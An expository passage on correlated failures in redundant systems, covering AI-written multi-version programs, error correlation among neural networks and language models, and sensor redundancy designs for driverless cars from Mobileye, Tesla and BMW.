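Cost was a major obstacle to multi-version programming until AI largely removed it. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems that write, run and correct code by themselves. They gave the original specification to 23 models from several companies and asked each for one program in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million more.

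Twenty-seven of these programs, more than half, never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The excess looks smaller than in 1986 partly because one program failed 10,469 times, which raises the number of joint failures expected by chance. Among the Rust programs alone, there were 419 joint failures, compared with about five expected by chance.

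Most of the failures came from one mistake in geometry. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, but a much smaller circle can sometimes contain them. If two points are 10 units apart and the third is 1 unit from the midpoint between them, the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle with a radius of 5 contains them. Programs from different companies' models and in different languages made this mistake, and many failed on exactly the same tests.

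Voting in threes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Again, much of the reduction came from outvoting one program, since the other 47 averaged only 173 failures. The vote could not correct the circle mistake when two of the three programs shared it. About 68 percent of the groups of three had no failures, compared with 56 percent of single programs.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in 224 programming problems, which suggests that shared failures are not peculiar to the single specification Knight and Leveson used. They used 12 language models, none of them among the strongest now available, and kept only programs that passed three basic tests. On average, a program had an 88 percent chance of passing all the remaining tests, and a majority vote of five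 raised this to 91 percent. That was 44 percent of the improvement independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was 24 percent. Changing the wording of the request made almost no difference.

Failures were more strongly correlated on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary tests. Even programs that failed on different tests often had the same underlying fault. In one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall totals instead of the arrangement of the input. The most reliable pair of models reached 97 percent in these votes, while the better of the two reached 98 percent alone.

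## Neural networks trained separately still make the same mistakes

The programs in the 1986 experiment failed together partly because different programmers overlooked the same special cases. But programmers don't write a neural network's rules. Training starts from random values and adjusts them to fit the examples, so two networks could in principle end up with quite different weaknesses. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) was an early direct test of whether they do.

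### Pairs of small image classifiers

The researchers trained pairs of small networks on two standard image collections, EMNIST (handwritten letters) and CIFAR10 (tiny colour photographs of animals and machines in ten classes). The networks in a pair could learn from different halves of the training images, differ by one layer, or use different methods of choosing their random starting values. The researchers trained all eight combinations of these differences ten times and recorded which test images each network got wrong.

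They measured the overlap with a correlation coefficient, ρ, which is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if both networks fail on exactly the same images.

| Training images | Letters: correlation | Letters: accuracy | Photographs: correlation | Photographs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same half | 0.71 | 91% | 0.73 to 0.74 | 72% |
| Different halves | 0.57 to 0.58 | 90% | 0.65 to 0.66 | 66% |

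Training the networks on separate images reduced the correlation between their errors the most. Changing the architecture or the starting values moved it by 0.01 at most. Even the most different networks failed together far more often than they would by chance. On the letters, each network was wrong about 10 percent of the time, so independent networks would both have been wrong on about 1 percent of the images. A correlation of 0.58 implies about 6 percent, which means that when one network failed, the other also failed roughly six times out of ten.

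The six-point fall in accuracy on the photographs is puzzling. According to the paper, every network learned from only half the images, to keep the comparison fair, so its accuracy should not depend on whether its partner saw the same half. The pairs may also have differed in some other way, which makes the exact benefit of separate data uncertain.

Both halves also came from the same collection, so examples that were rare in one were usually rare in the other. If an unusual way of writing "q" appears once in 10,000 letters, each half of 30,000 training images contains about three examples, and both networks learn it badly. Two carmakers that record their own data on similar roads would have the same problem with rare sights such as a person pushing a bicycle at night.

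Gottschalk and colleagues then sorted the test images into eight equal groups by entropy, which measures a network's uncertainty. For networks trained on different halves, the correlation in the most uncertain group was only 0.27 for letters and 0.23 for photographs. In the most certain group, it was 1.0 for letters and 0.99 for photographs. Confident errors are rare, so the high figures depend on few images, and a mislabeled image would count as a failure of both networks. Still, the pattern is bad for a backup, because a second network adds least when the first is confidently wrong and so gives no warning.

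Some inputs are harder than others, which explains much of the correlation in Eckhardt and Lee's model but may not explain all of it here. If entropy measured difficulty perfectly and nothing else linked the networks, their failures would be independent within each group of images with similar entropy. Statistical tests rejected independence even in the group with the highest entropy. But entropy measures difficulty only roughly, so differences in difficulty within a group may still cause some of the remaining correlation.

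### Training networks to fail differently

If networks do not develop different weaknesses by themselves, engineers can try to force them to. Gottschalk and colleagues added a penalty to the training. Whenever one network gave a wrong answer, the other incurred a penalty of

−log(1 − q),

where q is the probability it assigned to the same wrong answer. At 10 percent the penalty is 0.1, and at 90 percent it is 2.3. A weight sets how much the penalty counts compared with getting the right answer.

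For two networks on the letters, a moderate weight lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the accuracy of their combined answer by almost one point, from 93.5 percent. A very large weight brought the correlation below 0.3, but the average accuracy of the individual networks fell from 91 to 72 percent.

The loss of accuracy was clearer with five networks. Networks trained in the ordinary way were each right on 91 percent of the letters, with an average correlation of 0.67. A large penalty lowered the correlation to 0.43, but the five accuracies became 73, 91, 60, 51 and 39 percent. The share of images that at least one network got right fell from 96 to 93 percent. The training had reduced the correlation largely by making four of the networks worse at their task. Low correlation is therefore not enough to make a network a useful backup, since even random guessing would produce errors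 almost unrelated to those of the other networks.

### Five views of one digit

Different types of sensors give their networks different inputs. To imitate this, the researchers rotated three-dimensional models of handwritten digits to five angles and made a flat image at each one. They trained each network on images from only one angle.

This reduced the correlation much more than the other methods did, to an average of 0.24 without the penalty. It also made combining the networks worthwhile, as adding four networks to the first raised accuracy from 70 to 89 percent. When all five networks saw the same letters, accuracy rose only from 91 to 92 percent. Adding the penalty did not help further.

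Each network performed worse, with accuracies between 70 and 82 percent, because some angles hide the shape of a digit. Their failures were still not independent. All five networks were wrong on about 3 percent of the digits, while multiplying their error rates gives about 0.1 percent.

The experiment's five viewing angles differ less from one another than a camera, a radar and a lidar do. All five images show the same solid shape, and none records speed, heat or colour. The greater differences between real sensors could lower the correlation between their errors, but fog, blocked views and gaps in training data can still affect them all. Gottschalk and colleagues caution that their results do not directly apply to road sensors. The experiment does show that varying the inputs can help more than varying the architecture, but does not guarantee independent errors.

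### From correlation to joint failures

A correlation coefficient can be converted into a rate of joint failures. If two systems each fail with probability p, then

ρ = (P(both fail) − p²) / (p × (1 − p)).

The top of the fraction is the excess of joint failures over the product rule's prediction of p². The bottom is the largest excess possible, which occurs when the systems always fail together. Solving for the joint failures gives

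P(both fail) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

For a reliable system, 1 − p is almost 1, so this is approximately

ρp + p².

Take again two systems that each fail once in 10,000 times.

| Correlation | ρp | p² | Both fail about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.00000001 | 1 time in 100 million |
| 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.00000001 | 1 time in a million |
| 0.6 | 0.00006 | 0.00000001 | 6 times in 100,000 |

At a correlation of 0.6, adding a backup system reduces failures from 10 in 100,000 to 6 in 100,000. The product rule predicts far fewer failures than that.

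When failures are rare and equally common in both systems, the coefficient ρ is roughly the chance that one system fails on an input that the other has failed on (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017, *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*). If ρ is 0.6, the backup catches about four of every ten failures.

This reading is wrong if one system is much less reliable than the other. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the general formula, in which unequal failure rates keep the highest possible correlation below 1. If the main system fails once in 10,000 times and the backup once in 1,000, the correlation is only 0.32 even when the backup misses everything the main system misses. Engineers therefore need to look at the joint failures as well as the correlation.

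The correlation of 0.6 also comes from networks that were wrong on 10 percent of letters or a third of photographs. Systems that fail once in 10,000 times might have a lower correlation, or a higher one if their few failures all occur on scenes that are hard for any system.

### Why independence is as hard to prove as safety

Redundancy could make testing cheaper as well as driving safer. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much driving would be needed to prove that a perception system is safe enough. They started from the death rate in German traffic in 2019, which was about one per 250 million kilometres. They assumed that people would want a driverless car to be at least ten times safer, and that perception could account for at most half of the remaining risk. Perception could then cause at most one fatal crash per 5 billion kilometres.

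To show this with 95 percent confidence, the car would have to drive about three times as far, or 15 billion kilometres, without such a crash. This is because a car that averaged one fatal crash every 5 billion kilometres would have a 5 percent chance of driving 15 billion without one. With one camera frame every 10 metres, the test would require 1.5 trillion frames. Labelling them by hand would cost more than a trillion euros, about a third of Germany's economic output that year. These figures use the most favourable assumptions, several of which are guesses. The least favourable assumptions give 23,000 trillion frames.

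If two systems are independent and the car fails only when both do, each can fail as often as once in 71,000 kilometres, because the car would then fail about once in 5 billion kilometres (71,000 × 71,000). Testing both takes only 52.2 million frames. The table gives the results for the favourable case, and its last row is calculated the same way for a correlation of 0.6.

| What the developer tests | Each system may fail once in | Frames needed |
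|---|---|---|
| One system | 5 billion km | 1.5 trillion |
| Two systems, correlation 0 | 71,000 km | 52.2 million |
| Two systems, correlation 0.01 | 50 million km | 36.9 billion |
| Two systems, correlation 0.6 | 3 billion km | 2.2 trillion |

At a correlation of 0.6, testing the two systems separately takes more frames than testing the whole car, because each system has to be almost as safe as the car and the developer has to test both.

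To rely on the figure of 52.2 million, the developer must first prove that the correlation is no more than about 1 in 71,000. This takes many observations, because the uncertainty in a measured correlation shrinks only with the square root of their number. By the formula in the paper, it takes about 13.5 billion observations even if the true correlation is zero. The direct test takes about 15 billion, so almost none of the saving remains.

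A developer who has driven only a few million kilometres has had almost no chance to observe the systems failing together, so that driving provides little evidence that they do so less than once in 5 billion kilometres. Good results for each system separately cannot supply the missing evidence, because they are compatible with any correlation between the systems' failures.

A more modest claim takes much less driving to test. If the backup handles 300 failures of the main system in a row, the developer can be 95 percent confident that it fails on less than 1 percent of such failures. At one failure per 71,000 kilometres, collecting 300 takes about 21 million kilometres, less than a tenth of the distance Waymo's driverless cars have covered. But this would only support the claim that both systems fail together less than once in about 7 million kilometres, far from once in 5 billion.

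Berk and colleagues, who worked at the Technical University of Munich and with Audi, had already found how sensitive such calculations are to correlation between sensors' errors. Their hypothetical example had three identical sensors that vote, and a target of one dangerous perception error in 10 million hours. Testing against that target would take 40 hours if the sensors' errors were independent, but 19.2 million hours if they always coincided. A correlation of just 0.00001 made the system's errors about 7 million times more frequent than they would be if the sensors' errors were independent. The researchers expected that proving a low correlation would itself need a lot of driving, and Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much.

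Developers can also look for shared errors in simulators, which can produce any number of rare scenes, but a low correlation between the networks' errors in simulation may not hold on real roads. A stronger network can also check a weaker one on unlabelled recordings. This saves labelling costs but detects only the errors that the two networks do not share.

### More accurate models make more similar mistakes

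Since 2021, networks have become far more capable, and researchers have compared the errors of hundreds of them. Most of this work tests language models on written questions and vision-language models on questions about images. These tasks differ from detecting a pedestrian, but some driving software and monitors already use vision-language models.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company made the same mistakes more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures were different.

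In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that mistakes became more similar as capability increased, this time in 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers. Their measure corrects for how often two accurate models agree simply because both are right. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and the researchers did not establish what caused it.

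These studies measure something slightly different from ρ, because they also count whether two wrong answers match. Matching doesn't matter for a car that brakes if either system detects a hazard. If one network labels a trailer "sky" and the other labels it "bridge", both have missed it. Matching matters more when the car compares the two outputs to find errors, because it could tell from the different labels that something was wrong.

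Better models can fail together less often even when their failures are more correlated. Suppose each system's failure rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, while the correlation rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Joint failures fall from about 40 to 6 in 100,000. The car is safer, but the backup now works in only about four of every ten cases where the main system fails, down from six.

Choosing a backup from another developer helps a little. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 language models judge whether statements were true and read each model's judgment from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families (product lines) lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. Both models in these pairs still accepted 8.9 percent of the false statements, compared with 9.8 percent for pairs from the same family. With another way of reading the judgments, pairs from different families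 did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

The effect is small because these models were wrong so often that about half of their joint errors would have occurred by chance. Lowering ρ cannot remove those errors. When failures are rare, as they must be in a car, chance accounts for almost none of the joint failures, so the same reduction in ρ would cut them by more than a quarter, provided the replacement was just as accurate.

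### Vision-language models and the limits of voting

Results for images are closer to driving. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 vision-language models from eight families on about 20,000 questions about photographs. The correlation between models' errors averaged 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. A driving model and a monitor from different families would be less likely to fail together than two built from the same network, but their failures would still be far from independent.

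Even models from competing companies share many errors. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 17,056 questions. In each pair of models, both failed on 32 to 37 percent of the questions that at least one got wrong. If the two models err equally often, each shares about half of its errors with the other. When both failed, they did so for the same kind of reason in 71 to 76 percent of cases, according to another AI model's classification.

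Shared errors also seem to be more persistent. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) altered images that a model had already misclassified. In one group of tests, the model repeated its mistake 61 percent of the time when at least three-quarters of the models from other families had made the same mistake, and 27 percent of the time when a quarter or fewer had. In another group, the figures were 19 and 6 percent. The comparison does not control for the models' confidence, so it cannot show that errors persist because they are shared. The results suggest that waiting for a slightly different image may help a car least with the objects that every network gets wrong.

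With so much overlap, adding more models does little to improve accuracy. Bugaud calculated that the 17 models were equivalent to about three independent voters. A vote weighted by each model's accuracy was right on 86.7 percent of the questions, and the best single model on 86.3 percent. On 2.5 percent of the questions, the best model was right but the others outvoted it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models and found that the majority was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the votes alone didn't show which model was right.

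Correlations between pairs can also underestimate how often a whole group fails. Suppose three systems drive through 10,000 scenes, and each pair fails together on ten of them. All three pairs may fail on the same ten scenes, leaving the car with no working system, or on 30 different scenes, with the third system working each time. The pairwise correlations can be identical in both cases.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models from 21 providers were all marked wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That is 5.2 percent, while a standard calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3 percent. Seventeen problems is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would make every model appear wrong. A developer who adds a third or fourth system to a car should still count how often all the systems fail together, because the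 correlations between pairs do not determine that rate.

People may differ from one another more than these models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The size and direction of their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. The comparison is rough because the humans answered different questions, but it gives some reason to think that an attentive human would be a more independent check than another model.

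### Cameras, radar and lidar on real roads

None of these studies measured how often camera, radar and lidar systems fail on the same objects in real traffic. The closest work on detection is *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026), which proposes measures for systems that run several object detectors at once. These measures assess each object separately instead of scoring a whole image as right or wrong. This matters on a road, where two detectors can each find nine of ten pedestrians and miss either the same one or different ones.

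*Modeling and Measuring Redundancy in Multisource Multimodal Data for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines camera and lidar recordings to remove duplicates, such as two camera views of one car. This does not establish whether redundant systems will fail together, since two sensors that record the same object many times may still both fail to detect the next object.

Measuring shared misses is difficult even with good recordings. People usually label objects by looking at the camera images and lidar points. If a dark object at night appears in neither, they may not label it, and the test will then count no failure for either sensor, even though these are the errors a developer most needs to count. A separate record of what was on the road would avoid this. Researchers could create one by placing objects there themselves, but it would cover only the kinds of object they thought of.

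How a car combines sensor signals also limits what a developer can measure. Early fusion feeds the signals from all the sensors to one detector, so there is no second set of errors to compare. Gottschalk and colleagues point out that such a design has to go through the full direct test. A car with a separate network for each sensor type could at least record how often one network misses what another detects.

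## Mobileye's design: two separate sensor channels

Mobileye, the Israeli company whose camera chip was in the Tesla that crashed near Williston, has designed a driverless system with two separate channels, each a set of sensors with its own perception software. One channel drives using only cameras, and the other using only radar and lidar. The company calls the design True Redundancy and argues that the chance of both channels missing an object is the chance of one missing it multiplied by the chance of the other missing it.

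### Two systems in one car

Mobileye ran two fleets of test cars, one without radar or lidar and one without cameras, according to its *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020). Each set of sensors, or channel, has to detect everything on the road and build its own full picture of the surroundings, called a world model. The finished car relies mainly on the camera channel and uses the other as a safety backup.

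The camera channel is the harder of the two to build because cameras measure distance only indirectly, from cues such as perspective, shading and motion. Mobileye's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale* presents an unedited 40-minute video of a car driving through Jerusalem with twelve cameras and no other sensors. The drive shows that the channel can handle dense traffic, but 40 minutes is far too short to show how often it fails.

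Mobileye also builds some redundancy into each channel. One program in the camera channel recognises vehicles by their appearance in a single image, and another locates them by comparing the views from several cameras.

The second channel cannot back up the cameras on everything, since it has no way to check the colour of a traffic light.

### Early fusion against separate channels

Separate channels can't combine weak evidence from different sensors, which is the main advantage of early fusion. Suppose a detector needs 10 points of evidence to report an object, and a distant pedestrian provides 6 in the camera image and 6 in the lidar data. A fused detector has 12 points and reports her, but two separate channels have only 6 each and both miss her.

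Mobileye argues against fusion partly because a sensor can stop working properly. In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, Weast (2020), who worked for Mobileye's owner, Intel, gives the example of mud on a front camera. Software designed to use all the sensors together may be unable to interpret the road without the camera, but a separate radar and lidar channel is unaffected because it doesn't use cameras.

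In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Mobileye's chief executive and chief technology officer, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, also object to training one network on all the sensors together. Suppose that camera, radar and lidar are each wrong once in 1,000 scenes, independently, and that the camera signal is much harder to learn from than the other two. A network trained on all three first learns to use radar and lidar. These disagree in about two scenes per 1,000, and the network can only guess which is right, so it is wrong in about one. The camera signal could resolve these disagreements, but only those two scenes train the network to use it. By their theorem, the network would stay at this error rate for about 1,000 times as long as it would take to learn the camera signal alone. Three networks, each trained on one sensor and combined by majority vote, would be wrong in only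 about three scenes per million.

The theorem describes a simple artificial case and assumes independent errors, so it cannot show that the errors of real sensors are independent. Engineers can also reduce the problem with fusion by hiding some sensors from the network during training. Waymo's main perception network combines signals from all its sensors, and the company's low crash rate shows that fusion can work well in practice.

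However, fusion does not always compensate for a faulty sensor. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) simulated faults such as raindrops on a lens or a lidar knocked out of position in Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. They ran each scene with and without the fault to identify which unsafe behaviour it caused. More than 60 percent of the safety violations they found also occurred when they repeated the tests with a real car. Apollo processes camera and lidar data in separate networks before combining the results, so these failures are not specific to early fusion. They did not test a car with two complete channels.

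### The product of two chances

Shashua compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment. The argument begins with how safe a large fleet would have to be. American drivers travel 3.2 trillion miles a year and have about 6 million crashes with injuries. At an assumed average of 10 miles an hour, that is about one crash per 50,000 hours of driving. The table applies this rate to 100,000 robotaxis that each drive five hours a day.

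| Safety of the cars | Hours per injury crash | Crashes in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 50,000 | 10 a day |
| 10 times better | 500,000 | 1 a day |
| 100 times better | 5 million | 1 every 10 days |
| 1,000 times better | 50 million | 1 every 100 days |

Shashua considers the last row the minimum for a fleet of this size. Testing one perception system to that standard would take hundreds of millions of miles. Weast calculates that two channels could each fail as often as once in 10,000 hours, and both would fail together once in 100 million hours (10,000 × 10,000). That is 2,000 times the human figure of 50,000 hours, although Weast's paper gives 10,000 times.

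The calculation counts two failures in the same hour as simultaneous. Many perception failures last only seconds, so independent failures would overlap even less often than this. But the calculation assumes that the two channels do fail independently. If each channel fails once in 10,000 hours and the car needs 50 million hours between joint failures, the second channel can fail during at most one in 5,000 of the first channel's failures.

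Mobileye qualifies its claim by putting the word "independence" in quotation marks and saying that separating the sensor types increases it. But the same sentence defines this independence as the product rule, which would require the channels to be fully independent. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz state independence as a condition of their theorems.

The company's engineers have also proposed a weaker condition, in which joint failures may be up to c times as frequent as the product rule predicts:

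P(both fail) ≤ c × p₁ × p₂.

This allows for some correlation, but it helps only if c is small. For two channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours, c can be as high as 10,000, which would mean they always fail together. To meet the requirement of at most one joint failure in 50 million hours, c must be no more than 2.

Mobileye relies on redundant perception mainly for rare errors that nobody can predict or reproduce. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"* distinguishes these from three other types: planning errors, hardware and software faults that the car can identify, and perception errors that engineers can reproduce on a test track. Failing to detect a baby lying on the road is an example of a reproducible error, and the company aims to remove such errors through design and testing, however rarely the scene occurs. *The Mobileye safety methodology for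 fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) therefore requires a car to avoid unreasonable risks as well as match the human average. This makes the product rule less central to the company's safety case, but the rule still has to hold for the errors that testing does not find.

### What the two channels may still share

Separating the sensors removes one way an error can spread, but many others could remain, depending on how a company builds the rest of the car.

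| Possible shared part | How it could defeat both channels |
|---|---|
| Weather | Fog hides a pedestrian from the cameras and thins out the lidar points |
| Maps | An old map shows an open lane where there is now a construction site |
| Timing | A faulty clock makes both channels misplace moving objects |
| Calibration | A bent mounting tilts a camera and a lidar together |
| Labelling conventions | Training data for both channels omit the same kind of debris |
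| Prediction | Both channels detect a towed truck, but the car expects it to turn |
| Planning | Both channels detect a school bus, but the car decides to pass it |
| The designers' idea of what belongs on a road | Neither team prepares for a fire hose across the lane |

The first and fourth rows, and part of the third, concern the sensors themselves. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults of cameras, lidar and radar by origin instead of by sensor type, which makes common origins easier to find. For example, dirt can cover a camera lens, a lidar window and a radar cover, and vibration and heat can shift the alignment of sensors. The paper's five categories are hardware, environmental, calibration, software and synergistic faults. A synergistic fault arises when several causes interact.

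Possenti and colleagues note that fog, rain and snow reduce a lidar's range and the density of its points, so it can miss the same pedestrian as the camera. Mobileye's engineers are therefore only partly right to argue that cameras and lidar remain fairly independent even in fog because a camera misses objects while a lidar detects objects that are not there. Radar works much better in fog, which is a good reason to include it in the second channel, but in fog that channel has to rely on its weaker sensor.

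Possenti and colleagues also released software that adds 94 kinds of simulated fault to recordings, 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. They found few earlier studies of faults that occur together. Their taxonomy lists possible causes but doesn't estimate how often each occurs. It covers only the stages before the neural networks, so it excludes shared labels, prediction and planning.

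Mobileye's descriptions suggest that some of these later parts are shared. The company builds detailed maps from data that customers' cars collect, and Driving Vision News reports that the map and the objects detected by each sensor type enter the same decision block. A map can help both channels, for example by showing a lane that snow has covered, but it can also mislead both if the road has changed since it was mapped.

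Training labels may also link the two channels. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz describe software that labels recordings automatically, using a powerful lidar and knowledge of what happened next. It can identify an object when the car is close and then label the same object in earlier images, where it was only a few pixels wide. But a dark tyre that barely reflects laser light might never receive a label. A camera network trained on such recordings could learn to miss the same objects as the lidar, even though it never uses lidar on the road.

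The channels also share rules for safe driving. Mobileye (2020) says that each world model passes separately through Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for keeping safe distances. RSS assumes the worst behaviour that is reasonably foreseeable from other road users, so the car depends less on predicting what each one will do. Weast adds that these limits can keep the car safe while an object's label changes, as Herzberg's did in Tempe.

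However, both channels then depend on the same assumptions about what is foreseeable. In simplified form, the safe gap to a car ahead travelling at the same speed v is

v × t + v² / (2b) − v² / (2B),

where t is the response time, b is how hard the driverless car can brake, and B is the hardest braking it expects from the car ahead. At 20 metres a second, with a response time of half a second, b = 6 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the gap is 18 metres. If the car ahead hits a stationary truck and stops within 5 metres, the necessary gap is 38 metres. Both channels could measure every position correctly and the cars would still collide. Mobileye accepts some risks of this kind openly, because a car that allowed for every possible event would be too slow to use.

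### Adding a common cause to the calculation

BMW has published a more detailed way to calculate such risks. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour while the driver looks away from the road.

In the researchers' introductory example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. Over 1,000 encounters, one sensor misses no pedestrians, another misses one and the third misses two. Because a sensor with no misses could still have a small miss rate, the researchers estimate the rates as 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the sensors fail independently, at least two will miss the same pedestrian in about 11 of every million encounters. Testing the whole car would take about 100,000 successful stops to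 support the same estimate, about a hundred times as many encounters.

The researchers assume independence only "in this first analysis". They represent the sensors in a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from each uncertain event to the events whose probability it affects. Engineers can include a common cause such as fog by adding it to the diagram with an arrow to every sensor. The framework has a separate step for analysing dependent performance.

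An example with invented numbers shows how much one arrow can matter. Suppose one in every 100 encounters happens in fog. Each sensor misses one pedestrian in 1,000 in clear weather and one in 10 in fog, so its average miss rate is about 2 in 1,000, as in BMW's example.

| Calculation | At least two sensors miss, per million encounters |
|---|---|
| Average rates, assuming independence | 12 |
| Fog included as a common cause | 283 |

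Fog accounts for 280 of the 283 failures. The diagram makes the assumption visible and shows engineers what they need to measure, in this case miss rates in fog. But it can include only the causes they have thought of, so it helps less with the last row of the earlier table.

### When the channels disagree

The two channels will sometimes give different results, and the car then needs a rule for which to follow. Braking whenever any sensor detects a hazard misses the fewest hazards, but with three sensors it makes unnecessary braking about three times as frequent, according to Driving Vision News. Requiring sensors to agree before braking makes the car more likely to miss a real hazard, as the Florida crashes showed.

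With three sensors, the car can follow the majority, but only if the question has two answers. Three systems can give three different shapes for the lane ahead, with no majority among them. Mobileye therefore uses a rule called Primary-Guardian-Fallback:

1. The primary system proposes an answer, such as the shape of the lane.
2. The guardian checks whether that answer is valid, without proposing one of its own.
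3. If the guardian approves, the car uses the primary's answer. Otherwise, it uses the answer of the fallback system.

In deciding whether to brake, the camera could be the primary, the radar the guardian and the lidar the fallback. The car does what the camera and radar indicate if they agree and follows the lidar if they don't, which gives the same result as a majority vote. Radar and lidar, which share a channel in the original design, would have to work as separate systems.

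The rule gives a wrong answer only when at least two of the systems fail.

| Primary | Guardian | Fallback | Chance if each fails once in 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrongly approves | Right or wrong | 1 in a million |
| Wrong | Correctly rejects | Wrong | about 1 in a million |
| Right | Wrongly rejects | Wrong | about 1 in a million |

The total is about three in a million, but again only if the failures are independent. The second row shows how the rule could fail in fog even with a perfect guardian. If fog makes both the camera and the lidar miss a stopped car, the radar correctly rejects the camera's answer, but the car then follows the lidar's answer, which is also wrong. A safer version might also check the fallback's answer and slow down if neither answer passes.

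Channels can also disagree when both are right. If a box lies in the middle of a wide lane, one channel may plan to pass it on the left and the other on the right. Averaging the two paths would steer the car into the box. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) explains that simple voting is therefore unsuitable for channels built in different ways. The paper proposes that each channel evaluate the others' world models and planned paths. An arbiter, a program that chooses between channels, then gives control to the channel with the best safety score.

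To see whether switching could help, they ran three existing driving programs in the same simulated scenario. Even an advanced program made errors that the car could have avoided by switching to another, sometimes less advanced, program at the right moment. This supports keeping diverse channels, but finding the right moment is difficult, and the researchers left tests of the scoring method, in simulation and on the road, to future work.

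Cross-checks are also vulnerable to shared errors. *The Safety Shell* (2023) notes in a table of earlier designs that a separate safety channel can detect a mistake in the main world model only if the channel does not make the same mistake at the same time. The monitor in *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) compares the object lists of several AI perception models and excludes any that are inconsistent. If most of the models miss a pedestrian, such a monitor might exclude the one that detects her. The design also has a fallback path that uses no AI, which could help if its errors differ from those of the models.

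### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Tesla has taken the opposite approach and removed radar from its cars. The company argues that people drive by sight and roads are designed for human drivers, so cameras should be sufficient if the software is good enough. Cameras are also cheap, which lets Tesla put them in every car it sells and learn from a huge amount of driving. Elon Musk also argues that adding radar or lidar makes a car less safe, because the software has to choose which sensor to rely on when their readings conflict.

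The objection has some merit, because a poor second sensor can do more harm than good. In a billion scenes, 10,000 of which contain a hazard, a camera that misses 4 percent of hazards misses 400. If the two sensors' errors are independent, a radar that detects 90 percent of hazards finds 360 of those. The table uses the same assumption to show how reliable a radar warning is when the camera detects nothing.

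| Radar's false-alarm rate | Real hazards | False alarms | Share of warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 scenes | 360 | 1 million | 0.04% |
| 1 in 10 million scenes | 360 | 100 | 78% |

In the first case, the car should nearly always ignore the radar, which then adds little except work. In the second, it should brake. Engineers can therefore resolve conflicts between sensors if they know how often each sensor is wrong, and the solution may be to remove a bad one. Driving Vision News reports Mobileye's claim that its new imaging radar can detect a stationary vehicle under a bridge, which Tesla's older radars had difficulty doing.

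Uncertainty about the road also remains after a sensor is removed. If a camera fails to distinguish a white trailer from the sky, a car with only cameras has no conflicting reading and drives into the trailer. If a second type of sensor detects the trailer, the disagreement at least gives the car a reason to slow down.

Mobileye agrees with Tesla that cameras should be the main sensors, and its camera channel is designed to drive the car without the other sensors. They disagree about whether cameras can become reliable enough without a backup. Mobileye's Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz expect the many kinds of rare events to keep progress slow, and cite data that Tesla owners reported online in 2024. These reports are a weak basis for comparison because volunteers chose what to record, the software has changed since, and the company citing them is Tesla's rival.

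Tesla's camera-only approach is cheaper. Driving Vision News puts the cost of Mobileye's advanced driver-assistance system at $2,000 to $2,500, and the version that lets the driver look away on motorways at $4,500 to $6,000. The more expensive version adds lidar, more radar and more computing. A cheaper system can go into more cars, and if it is safer than human drivers, it may prevent more crashes in total than a better system that few people can afford. But this argument depends on camera-only cars being safe enough without a driver. Comparing Tesla's and Waymo's crash records would not isolate the effect of the sensors, because the companies also use different software and maps and drive in different places.

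### Objects that deceive cameras and lidar together

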